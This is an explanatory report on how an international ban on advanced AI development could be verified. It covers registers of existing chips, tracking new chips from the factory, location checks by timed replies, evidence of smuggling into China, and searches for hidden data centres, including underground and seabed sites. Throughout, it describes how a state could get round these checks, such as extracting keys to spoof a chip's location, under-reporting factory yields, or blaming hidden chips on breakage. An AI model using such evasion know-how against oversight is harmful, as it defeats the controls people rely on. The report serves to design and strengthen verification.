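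The remainder may have innocent explanations. Owners throw away dead chips without keeping a receipt, or sell a few servers to a buyer who later goes bankrupt. A clerk may enter an eight-chip server as one chip. Officials can also make mistakes when converting dozens of chip models into H100e.

The pattern of discrepancies can help inspectors distinguish concealment from clerical errors and breakage. Clerical errors should run in both directions, so some sites will have more chips than the records list. Broken chips should be spread over many owners, with more among older and more heavily used machines. Concealment is more likely if the missing chips trace to a few buyers, to companies with no visible business, or to deliveries in the months before the deal. A careful government would try to pass off its hidden chips as ordinary breakage, but it couldn't do this with paperwork alone if the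 rules counted a chip as destroyed only when an inspector had seen the remains.

Two countries can also disagree about what they are counting. Chinese companies rent many chips in foreign data centres. A register organised by location would list those chips under a host country such as Malaysia, while an estimate of China's computing power would include them. If inspectors mixed the two methods, they could count the same chips twice or miss them.

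Outsiders' attempts to count China's chips suggest how well a rival could estimate a country's computing power without access to its records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) added up every channel of supply, including legal imports, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity abroad. A companion article estimated the total from the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and run their models. The two independent estimates both came to about 2.8 million H100e. That is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within a factor of ten, mainly because smuggling and remote access are hard to detect. In April it attributed more than a third of China's computing power to remote access, but by November, using a new model, it put the share at about a fifth.

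A 10% error in the total would be 280,000 H100e, far more than a covert project would need to break MIRI's limits. Governments presumably have better information than a newsletter, but the people compiling the register would need access to company records and buildings to reduce the error to about 1%.

### How many chips might stay hidden

Nobody has tested such a register, so every estimate of the unmonitored stock (the chips the authorities fail to find) depends heavily on judgement. One MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would go unmonitored, but admits that nobody knows. The guess covers chips hidden before the agreement and gaming chips modified and pooled afterwards, though gathering enough gaming chips would be easy to notice. Even the upper end is below Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so the researcher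 must expect the authorities to recover a good part of the smuggled chips.

A supplement on covert projects that accompanies the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives a more formal estimate. It assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips one year before a deal, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. Under these assumptions, it estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

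According to Astral Codex Ten, most chips are in data centres too big to hide, and investigators can trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, except any that China could divert without leaving clear evidence in those records. The AI Futures Project describes its estimate of this remainder as best-guess modelling and acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about it. The modellers had to choose many of the inputs without much data.

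Readers have quoted the median from this work as both about 0.5% of world computing power and about 1.5 million H100e. These figures agree only if the world has about 300 million H100e. The scenario has about 200 million at the start of 2029, the year of the deal. At AI 2027's growth rate of 2.25-fold a year, the total would reach 300 million by the middle of that year, so the figures are consistent with a deal signed around then.

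In one branch of its story, the team assumed that the covert project had 500,000 H100e, which is a third of the median but still inside the 80% range. Astral Codex Ten's summary assumes that 1.5% of chips stay hidden, which is slightly above the top of the range and is probably a cautious round number. The percentage is easy to confuse with the median of 1.5 million, but 1.5% of 300 million would be 4.5 million.

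| Estimate | H100e hidden | Share of world total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher | 10,000–500,000 | 0.05–2.5% of 20 million | Personal guess |
| AI Futures Project, 80% range | 300,000–4.2 million | 0.1–1.4% of 300 million | Model with judgemental inputs |
| AI Futures Project, median | 1.5 million | 0.5% of 300 million | Same model |
| AI Futures Project, scenario branch | 500,000 | 0.25% of 200 million | Assumption for the story |
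| Astral Codex Ten | 4.5 million | 1.5% of 300 million | Summary of the model |

The world totals in the table are approximate. The 20 million is AI 2027's projection for the start of 2026, around the time of the MIRI guess. The AI Futures Project's median is three times the MIRI researcher's upper estimate in number of chips, but it falls well within the MIRI range as a share of the world total. Most of the apparent disagreement arises because the two estimates are for different dates.

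The median of 1.5 million also doesn't account for the chance of detection after the diversion. A covert project has to house and power its chips and find people to run them, and any of this might expose it. The AI Futures Project is very confident that no covert project remains by 2040 in its scenario, because of better technology such as lie detectors. It is less sure about detection without that technology, but still thinks the authorities would very likely find a project with 500,000 H100e.

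### Hoarding before a deal

The AI Futures Project assumes China would have a year's head start because governments and companies would anticipate a ban. An unregistered chip becomes much more valuable once all the others are monitored. Even a government that intends to comply may want a secret reserve of chips in case its rival cheats.

Advance warning of export controls has already led buyers to build up supplies. According to Heim, the industry leaked restrictions in July 2024 that the United States did not impose until December. In those five months, Chinese firms stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory, an essential component of AI chips, to last them for the next few years. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, and that many Nvidia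 H200s are said to be in Hong Kong.

Companies built these stockpiles for business and had no reason to expect a global inventory, so many of the purchases should appear in somebody's accounts. A register that goes back several years would therefore capture much of the ordinary hoarding, even if buying surged in the last few months. It would be less effective against a state that used its year of warning to set up false buyers, or that stockpiled memory and other components instead of finished chips.

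Scher and colleagues want countries to disclose their major sites voluntarily before the agreement starts, and want AI companies that know it is coming to install monitoring equipment in advance. These steps would speed up the count, but they would also alert everyone else that a ban is coming and prompt them to start hiding chips. It is probably better to accept this drawback and begin collecting sales records at once, which needs no treaty and makes later purchases riskier to conceal.

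### Growth and wear

If an inventory misses the same percentage of chips each year, the number it misses grows with the world total. AI 2027 forecast that this total would rise from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. An inventory that missed 0.5% would leave 50,000 H100e unaccounted for in March 2025 and 500,000 in December 2027. If the total reached 300 million, it would miss 1.5 million, and the authorities would have to cut their error to less than 0.02% to keep the hidden stock at 50,000.

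How much this matters depends on the kind of ban. MIRI's limits are fixed amounts of computation, so the absolute number of hidden chips matters, and after a three-year delay at that growth rate, the same percentage error would hide about eleven times as many chips. Under Plan A, the permitted companies grow too. At the start of 2029 they would devote around 100 million H100e to AI research, 200 times what the covert project has in the branch where it has 500,000, but the hidden chips could still be enough to do something dangerous.

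Once the authorities control new production, any hidden stock of chips shrinks over time, because chips break and the owner can't easily replace them. The MIRI researcher who made the guess about hidden chips knows of no good estimate of how long this takes. Some of the most useful public data come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes how Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faulty chips and faults in their memory interrupted training 220 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the failure rate would be about 9% a year.

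The true rate of permanent failures in that period was probably lower, since engineers can fix some faults by restarting or repairing the machine. But the data cover less than two months, so they don't show how often chips fail after five or ten years. A hidden stock of 500,000 chips would shrink to about 195,000 in a decade if 9% failed each year, or to about 370,000 if 3% did. A covert project could slow the losses by taking parts from dead machines. Chips kept switched off should also last longer, but the project couldn't use them during that time.

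Uncertainty about failure rates also makes the original count harder. If a million chips have each run for two years, a failure rate of 3% a year would leave about 59,000 of them broken, and a rate of 9% about 172,000. An owner who had hidden the difference of 113,000 chips could blame normal wear unless inspectors insisted on seeing the broken ones.

Chips also wear out more slowly than software improves. If 9% of the hidden chips fail each year, a 10% annual improvement in algorithms would offset the loss, and even the lower estimates of recent progress are far higher. A hidden stock will therefore become less dangerous with age only if the ban on research also holds.

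## Tracking new chips from factory to data centre

A hidden stock of chips shrinks only if its owner can't replace the ones that break, so the authorities also have to track every new AI chip from the factory onwards. This should be easier than finding old chips, because few companies can make advanced chips and inspectors can be present when production starts. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They argue that a covert data centre may be hard to detect and that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, whereas all the chips come through a narrow supply chain.

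### What inspectors would count

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip and sends the design to a factory. The factory's lithography machines use light and patterned plates, called masks, to print the design onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The factory then cuts the wafer into dies. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit next to the processor. A packaging plant joins dies and memory into a finished chip, and a server maker installs the chips, often eight to a machine.

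| Stage | Main companies | What an inspector counts | What it should match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei | Designs sent for manufacture | Sets of masks at the factories |
| Lithography machines | ASML, alone at the most advanced level | Machines and their working hours | Wafers the factory reports |
| Fabrication | TSMC for nearly all the most advanced chips; SMIC in China | Wafers started, good dies, failed dies | Dies received for packaging, plus scrap |
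| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks made and sold | Stacks inside finished chips |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips, by serial number | Dies and memory stacks delivered |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Dell, Supermicro and others | Chips in each server | Chips arriving at registered sites |

Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 dies on each, and 70% of the dies pass their tests. That gives 420,000 good dies. If each chip needs one die and six memory stacks, the packaging plant should receive 2.52 million stacks. If 2% of the chips fail during packaging, 411,600 working chips should come out, enough for 51,450 eight-chip servers. Inspectors could do the same calculation with real figures.

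The share of dies that pass testing is the easiest number to falsify. If the factory in the example reported 68% instead of 70%, it could hide 12,000 good dies, and an outsider would have trouble proving that the true figure was higher. Inspectors could watch the factory destroy its failed dies, or test a sample themselves. They could also check the memory supply, since finishing those 12,000 chips would take 72,000 stacks from another company. The stockpile of memory that Chinese firms built up in 2024 would weaken this check unless somebody counted it first.

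### China's own factories

These comparisons work best when the records come from companies in different countries with no common interest in lying. A Taiwanese factory, a South Korean memory maker and an American server company would all have to falsify their records to hide the same chips. But in China, SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips, and Chinese firms are developing their own high-bandwidth memory. A government that controlled every stage could order each company to leave out the same chips, and the totals would still match.

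IFP, an American think tank, projected that China's chip output would be only 1–4% of that of American chip designers in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. Even this small share could matter. AI 2027 projects that the world will add about 25 million H100e during 2026. If most of this is American and IFP's percentages refer to computing power, China would make very roughly 250,000 to 500,000 H100e that year. The upper figure equals the computing power of the whole covert project in one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario.

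Chinese chips are also harder to use for training. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, wrote that Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI (2026) studied 1,604 Chinese job advertisements and guesses that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely for the initial training of large ones. One exception is GLM-Image, which the Chinese company Zhipu trained entirely on domestic chips in early 2026. A covert project would care less about cost and convenience than a commercial laboratory does, so it might well accept worse chips that no foreigner had counted.

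One response is to limit what the factories can make. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict sales to China of etching tools and the older lithography machines its factories depend on. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that the bill would apply to whole companies rather than single factories, because a firm can buy a machine for an old plant and later move it to an advanced one. The restrictions would slow uncounted production but give China more reason to build machines that no foreign supplier could track. Foreign maintenance engineers are also among the few outsiders who see how many machines a factory is running.

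For a treaty, the more direct solution is to station inspectors permanently in SMIC's factories. China would presumably demand the same access to factories in the United States, where its officials could otherwise see nothing. Without inspectors at SMIC, the regime would track China's chip imports well but its domestic production poorly.

### From the factory gate to the data centre

Even a perfect count at the factory doesn't show who ends up with the chips, since the buyer may be a front, as Huawei's proxy was at TSMC. So inspectors need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who holds each chip and where, from manufacture to destruction. Each time a chip moves, the sender and the receiver would both report its serial number, and inspectors would investigate any chip reported as sent but not as received.

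Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to track chips. Employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This was expensive, open to abuse and hard to extend to millions of chips. A treaty body could afford more staff than a chip company would want to pay for, but it would still have to follow chips through a complicated trade. A chip may pass from its designer through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and a smuggler can divert it at any of those sales.

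A single inspection is not enough, because even an accurate count of the chips in a data centre does not show where they will be a month later. In 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using banned Nvidia chips that had first been installed in data centres in countries where they were legal. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), companies that develop server equipment inspected the installations before they were dismantled and the chips were shipped to China. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping security cameras in data centres to make sure that declared chips stay there.

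US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in AI chip shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal a smuggling route, including middlemen who never appear on an invoice. But officials used the devices only on shipments they already suspected, and a recipient who finds one can leave it behind.

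### Timing a chip's reply

A chip could also help prove its own location. Each chip would hold a private key, a secret number that lets it sign messages in a way that others can check but can't imitate. A trusted server would send the chip a new random number and time how long the signed reply takes to come back, which limits how far away the chip can be. The reply can't be prepared in advance because nobody knows the number until the server sends it.

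Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel from the server to the chip and back. A chip that replies within *t* milliseconds is therefore at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in five milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. The true distance is usually much shorter, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Someone cheating could make a chip seem further from the server than it is by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem closer than it is, because the signal can't travel faster than light.

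This method depends on the key staying inside the chip. If somebody extracts it, a cheap device next to the server in Singapore can answer for a chip in another country, and the reply will arrive quickly enough to pass the check. Scher and Thiergart consider this the method's main security problem. They expect chips would need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on the method against a government. Theft of a manufacturer's master key, which certifies that each chip's own key is genuine, would be worse, because the thief could certify keys for any number of chips that did not exist.

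The method is also accurate only to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is good enough for export controls, which mostly need to establish which country a chip is in, but much less useful for a ban, because a government could move chips from a declared site to a secret one across town. A timed reply also can't show who is using the chip remotely.

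A smuggled chip may never respond. The authorities would know its serial number, but not whether it had been smuggled or had broken down. At a failure rate of 9% a year, the upper estimate for Meta's H100s, about 250 chips in a fleet of a million would stop responding every day. Inspectors would have to see the failed chips in person, as they would when compiling the original register.

CSET compared timed replies with GPS, video calls, inventory software, mailing chips in for inspection and several other methods. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's researchers, explains that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed replies and physical inspections met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies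 did. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only location verification system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

However, the cost comparison is for finding smugglers, and a treaty has to deal with governments that can attack the chip's security. Against them, a treaty would probably have to rely mainly on physical inspection, with inspectors using timed replies to decide where to go first.

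China has objected to having such functions in its chips at all. Its main cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to question it about possible backdoors, hidden features that would let an outsider spy on a chip or control it. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia says customers install its tracking software themselves and that the software has no concealed access, though it is unclear whether the company could remotely disable a chip. China's objection is reasonable, because a chip that reports its position to an American server might expose a military site, and software that can be updated from abroad could later acquire new functions. The United States would have similar doubts about code written by Huawei. Jointly controlling the servers and publishing the tracking software's code would help, but China might still prefer cameras and seals, which its own engineers can examine.

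### American law and Nvidia's software

The United States may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott approved adding it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. Scott's approval was the last one needed from congressional leaders, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress must still pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

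The Chip Security Act might not lead to timed replies. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines a March 2026 version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could remove incriminating evidence beforehand unless audits are random or come at very short notice. Eastland reports that the bill changed little before it was added to the defence package and would still allow inventory monitoring instead of location tracking.

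In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly questioned whether tracking is feasible, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing.

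On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. A year earlier, it had presented the software as an optional service to help customers manage their machines. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and now monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has said that tens of millions of its chips are in service in approved countries, so the software probably covers less than 1% of them.

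Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date, named the chip models concerned or explained what happens to a company that refuses. The software relies on signed reports from the customer's own machines, and Nvidia supports the signatures only on its two newest chip generations. Owners of H100s can report their chips, but the software can't confirm cryptographically that those chips are genuine and unaltered. The software would be a useful start for a register of honest owners, but it would do much less to expose a state that had decided to cheat.

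### What smuggling reveals

American export controls are the best real-world test of how well anyone can track AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, was about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and about a third of China's.

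Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first starts with the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100 chips that prosecutors or journalists say have gone missing. Two cases account for most of the total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites.

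Epoch AI reduces this total to allow for false accusations and for chips that never arrived, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the trade, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. It bases this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on the rate chosen. In a simplified calculation, if 150,000 H100e of the reported chips reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, about 190,000 at 80%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI's own model gives a median of 530,000 for this side.

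The second estimate is based on sales in China's black market. It multiplies the number of sellers, which Epoch AI puts at between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each one sells, which could range from a few hundred to more than ten thousand a year. With an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling, the median is 700,000. The two results are close but not fully independent, since some cases appear in both. Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk were lower but within Epoch AI's range.

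More evidence has come in since April. In September, Epoch AI found trade figures consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 restricted Nvidia B300 chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom because monitoring software on the machines was visible from outside.

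Nvidia says that smuggling is insignificant. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson puts it at less than 0.5% of controlled products, based on recent court cases. But court cases include only smugglers who were caught, so this figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the whole trade. Nvidia also has an interest in reporting a low figure.

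### Identifying chips from a finished model

In November 2026, the non-profit research group Unemployment Labs found evidence in published AI models that developers had used restricted chips. Developers start training by filling a model with random-looking weights, which software generates from a number called a seed. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, so where each number in the sequence ends up depends on how many cores the chip has. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100, have 132 cores, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152.

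Training changes most of a model's initial weights but leaves a few unchanged. For instance, a model has a row of weights for each word or symbol in its vocabulary, and the row may keep its initial values if the symbol never appears in the training data. The researchers searched for the seed and number of cores that would reproduce these unchanged weights. Six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from sale to China without a licence.

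They then repeated the first step on real hardware. The Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows and an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, while the B300 failed.

The researchers also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. A method that was wrong 12% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right, so the exact matches on real chips are stronger evidence.

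The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the researchers' warning that their results don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the rules, so the link is not proof of smuggling. The developers may have rented the chips in another country, which was apparently legal. They could also have created the initial weights on one type of chip and done the training on another. The researchers estimate that the five largest training runs together needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, but have little confidence in this figure.

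The method compares individual weights exactly, so it can't be used on a model that customers can query but whose weights are private. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* therefore notes that it works only on open models. A covert project would have no reason to publish its weights, and now that the method is public, a careful developer could avoid leaving the traces. Inspectors could still use it on models at declared sites, or on leaked or stolen weights. If a country had declared only Hopper chips and the method showed that one of its models began on a Blackwell, the country would have to explain the discrepancy.

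### Would a treaty leak as much?

Export controls have had weaknesses that a treaty could avoid. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so dealers there can advertise, and the police have no reason to stop them. Under a treaty, China would have promised to police the trade. The rules have also kept changing. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay just within the first limits, and the US government took a year to ban them. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in that year. Those chips show how much a badly drawn rule can let through without smuggling, but Epoch AI's estimate excludes them because they were legal.

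There was also no register of chips, so American officials have had to work from tips, trade data and occasional visits. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise says the officials aim to break up large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible. A treaty that tracked every serial number should do considerably better against private smugglers.

Tracking might work less well against a state. The dealers Epoch AI counted were visible because they needed customers, and reporters could contact them. A government collecting chips for one secret project would not advertise, and it could use its customs service to help the shipment through. It would also pay more. Smuggled chips have sold in China for perhaps one and a half to two times the normal price, and a ban would push the value of an unregistered chip much higher.

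Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Reported cases would account for nearly half of that if all of them are genuine, leaving about 1.6% of the world total undetected. This is slightly above 1.4%, the top of the AI Futures Project's range for covert diversion by China. Staying within that range therefore seems to require a system that works better than today's export controls. Such a system is plausible for chips that cross a border, but smuggling data are almost no help in estimating how many chips a country could divert from its own production.

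## Searching for undeclared computing sites

Running a large number of unregistered chips takes a building with a big electricity supply and a way to get rid of heat. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW, as much as roughly 120,000 American homes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) gives a figure for a smaller site that is equivalent to 120 MW at this size. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates about 150 MW by including servers and network switches as well as the chips.

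Newer chips need much less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* reports that one Google data centre in Nebraska has about 199,000 H100e running on 237 MW, or 119 MW per 100,000. Epoch AI projects that by late 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW, or 44 MW per 100,000. Cooling and electrical losses might add about a fifth to these figures. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, chips five years newer than the H100 could do the work of the 130 MW site on about 12 MW. But if a ban stopped a covert project from getting new chips, it would still need as much power as the old chips require.

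| What observers look for | How they observe it | What it can be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Repeated satellite images, building permits | A warehouse, a factory or an ordinary data centre |
| Electricity use | Utility records, images of substations and turbines | A cryptocurrency mine, a smelter, a paper mill |
| Heat | Infrared cameras on satellites, aircraft or drones | Any industrial building that gives off heat |
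| Cooling equipment | High-resolution images | At smaller sizes, a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| Network links | Volume and routes of internet traffic | Ordinary business or household traffic |
| Supplier orders | Sales records for chillers, generators and similar equipment | An ordinary data centre |

### Satellite and infrared images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find and measure AI data centres from public sources. They look for outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. They then use the number and diameter of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, which gives a rough figure for the site's power. For one building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, they estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated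 in a permit.

Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The error can be larger if its researchers misidentify equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of chips.

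Satellite images are better for following a known site than for finding a new one, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The report compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the developer's announcements. In April 2025, the developer said that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of servers the owner plans to install. But FAS warns that a finished data hall can look too ordinary for analysts to recognise unless they already know where it is, and that smaller data centres often occupy existing buildings.

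Epoch AI's searches mostly begin with a news story, a company statement or a database. Its researchers recognised one group of Amazon buildings in Mississippi after reading which county they were in. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%. Intelligence agencies should be able to find a larger share because they have better satellites and many more analysts, but covert sites would be harder to find than most of those in the database, whose owners were mostly not trying to hide.

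Large sites are much easier to spot than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100e would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but would need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building that size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100e could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

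By one estimate, satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e. The estimate rests on a single piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four misses are not much evidence, and a government might find smaller sites. It might also miss larger ones, since the sample was not made up of disguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a hidden site of 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out completely, though they, like Scher and colleagues, expect one of that size to be hard to hide.

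Infrared images can show whether a finished building is in use. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a blog post by the monitoring company SynMax, describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data hall that was due to start in October 2025. The cooling units were installed but uniformly cold, so the hall was not yet running. Satellites can increasingly do similar work, and HotSat-2, a commercial one launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources 3.5 metres across. A hot roof shows only that something inside uses a lot of energy, so infrared works best on a building that already looks suspicious for another reason.

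### Electricity, networks and suppliers

An AI data centre uses electricity day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. Anyone with access to utility records can search for large customers whose demand hardly varies. But many other businesses also have flat demand, including smelters, chemical plants, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to tell apart from AI data centres because they are also buildings full of hot computers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

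Grid analysis also requires the electricity company's cooperation, which a government running a covert project can forbid. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the company's records at all. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a major power could supply a secret site without building a power station. Other generators are easier to see. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permits for only 15.

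Network traffic is of limited use for finding undeclared computing sites. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but almost all of it stays inside the building. The remaining traffic is modest and irregular, and a state can disconnect a secret site from the internet.

Suppliers could provide better leads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a data centre needs many specialised components besides AI chips, and the companies selling them keep records. A delivery of industrial chillers to an address with no declared data centre would be worth investigating. Permits can help too. In many places, owners need one for backup diesel generators, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. But these leads would produce many false alarms. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went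 to work other than AI.

### Underground and on the seabed

Putting a data centre in a mine or tunnel hides the building from satellites, but not the digging or the heat that must eventually come out. A government could pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. Ground sensors can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, and vibration from fans and compressors, and seismic sensors work even when nothing is visible on the surface. These sensors have to be close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country. They also warn that the owner could dampen the vibrations.

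In their September 2026 study, Teague and colleagues ask whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The underwater data centres built so far have been far smaller. Microsoft's Project Natick sank a sealed capsule with 864 servers off Orkney in 2018 and raised it two years later. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan, with about 400 servers in each.

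Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares. Submarine cables could supply the power, since existing ones carry much more than 200 MW, and seawater is an excellent coolant. Maintenance would be much harder. In Meta's 54-day run on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix a fault by reseating a connector or cleaning a fibre, but nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule. A state could install many spare connections and accept the extra cost and delay. Faults would matter less if it only wanted to run a finished model, because one failed server need not stop the others.

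Infrared satellites would probably not find such a site. The expected warming of the water is the heat output divided by the heat capacity of the water flowing past. For a cluster releasing 200 MW, Teague and colleagues assume a current 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep moving at 0.17 metres per second:

200,000,000 W ÷ (4,000,000 J/m³°C × 0.17 m/s × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.3°C

That warming is no greater than the natural variation in sea-surface temperature, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce it further. The surface of a calm lake might warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which a satellite could plausibly detect.

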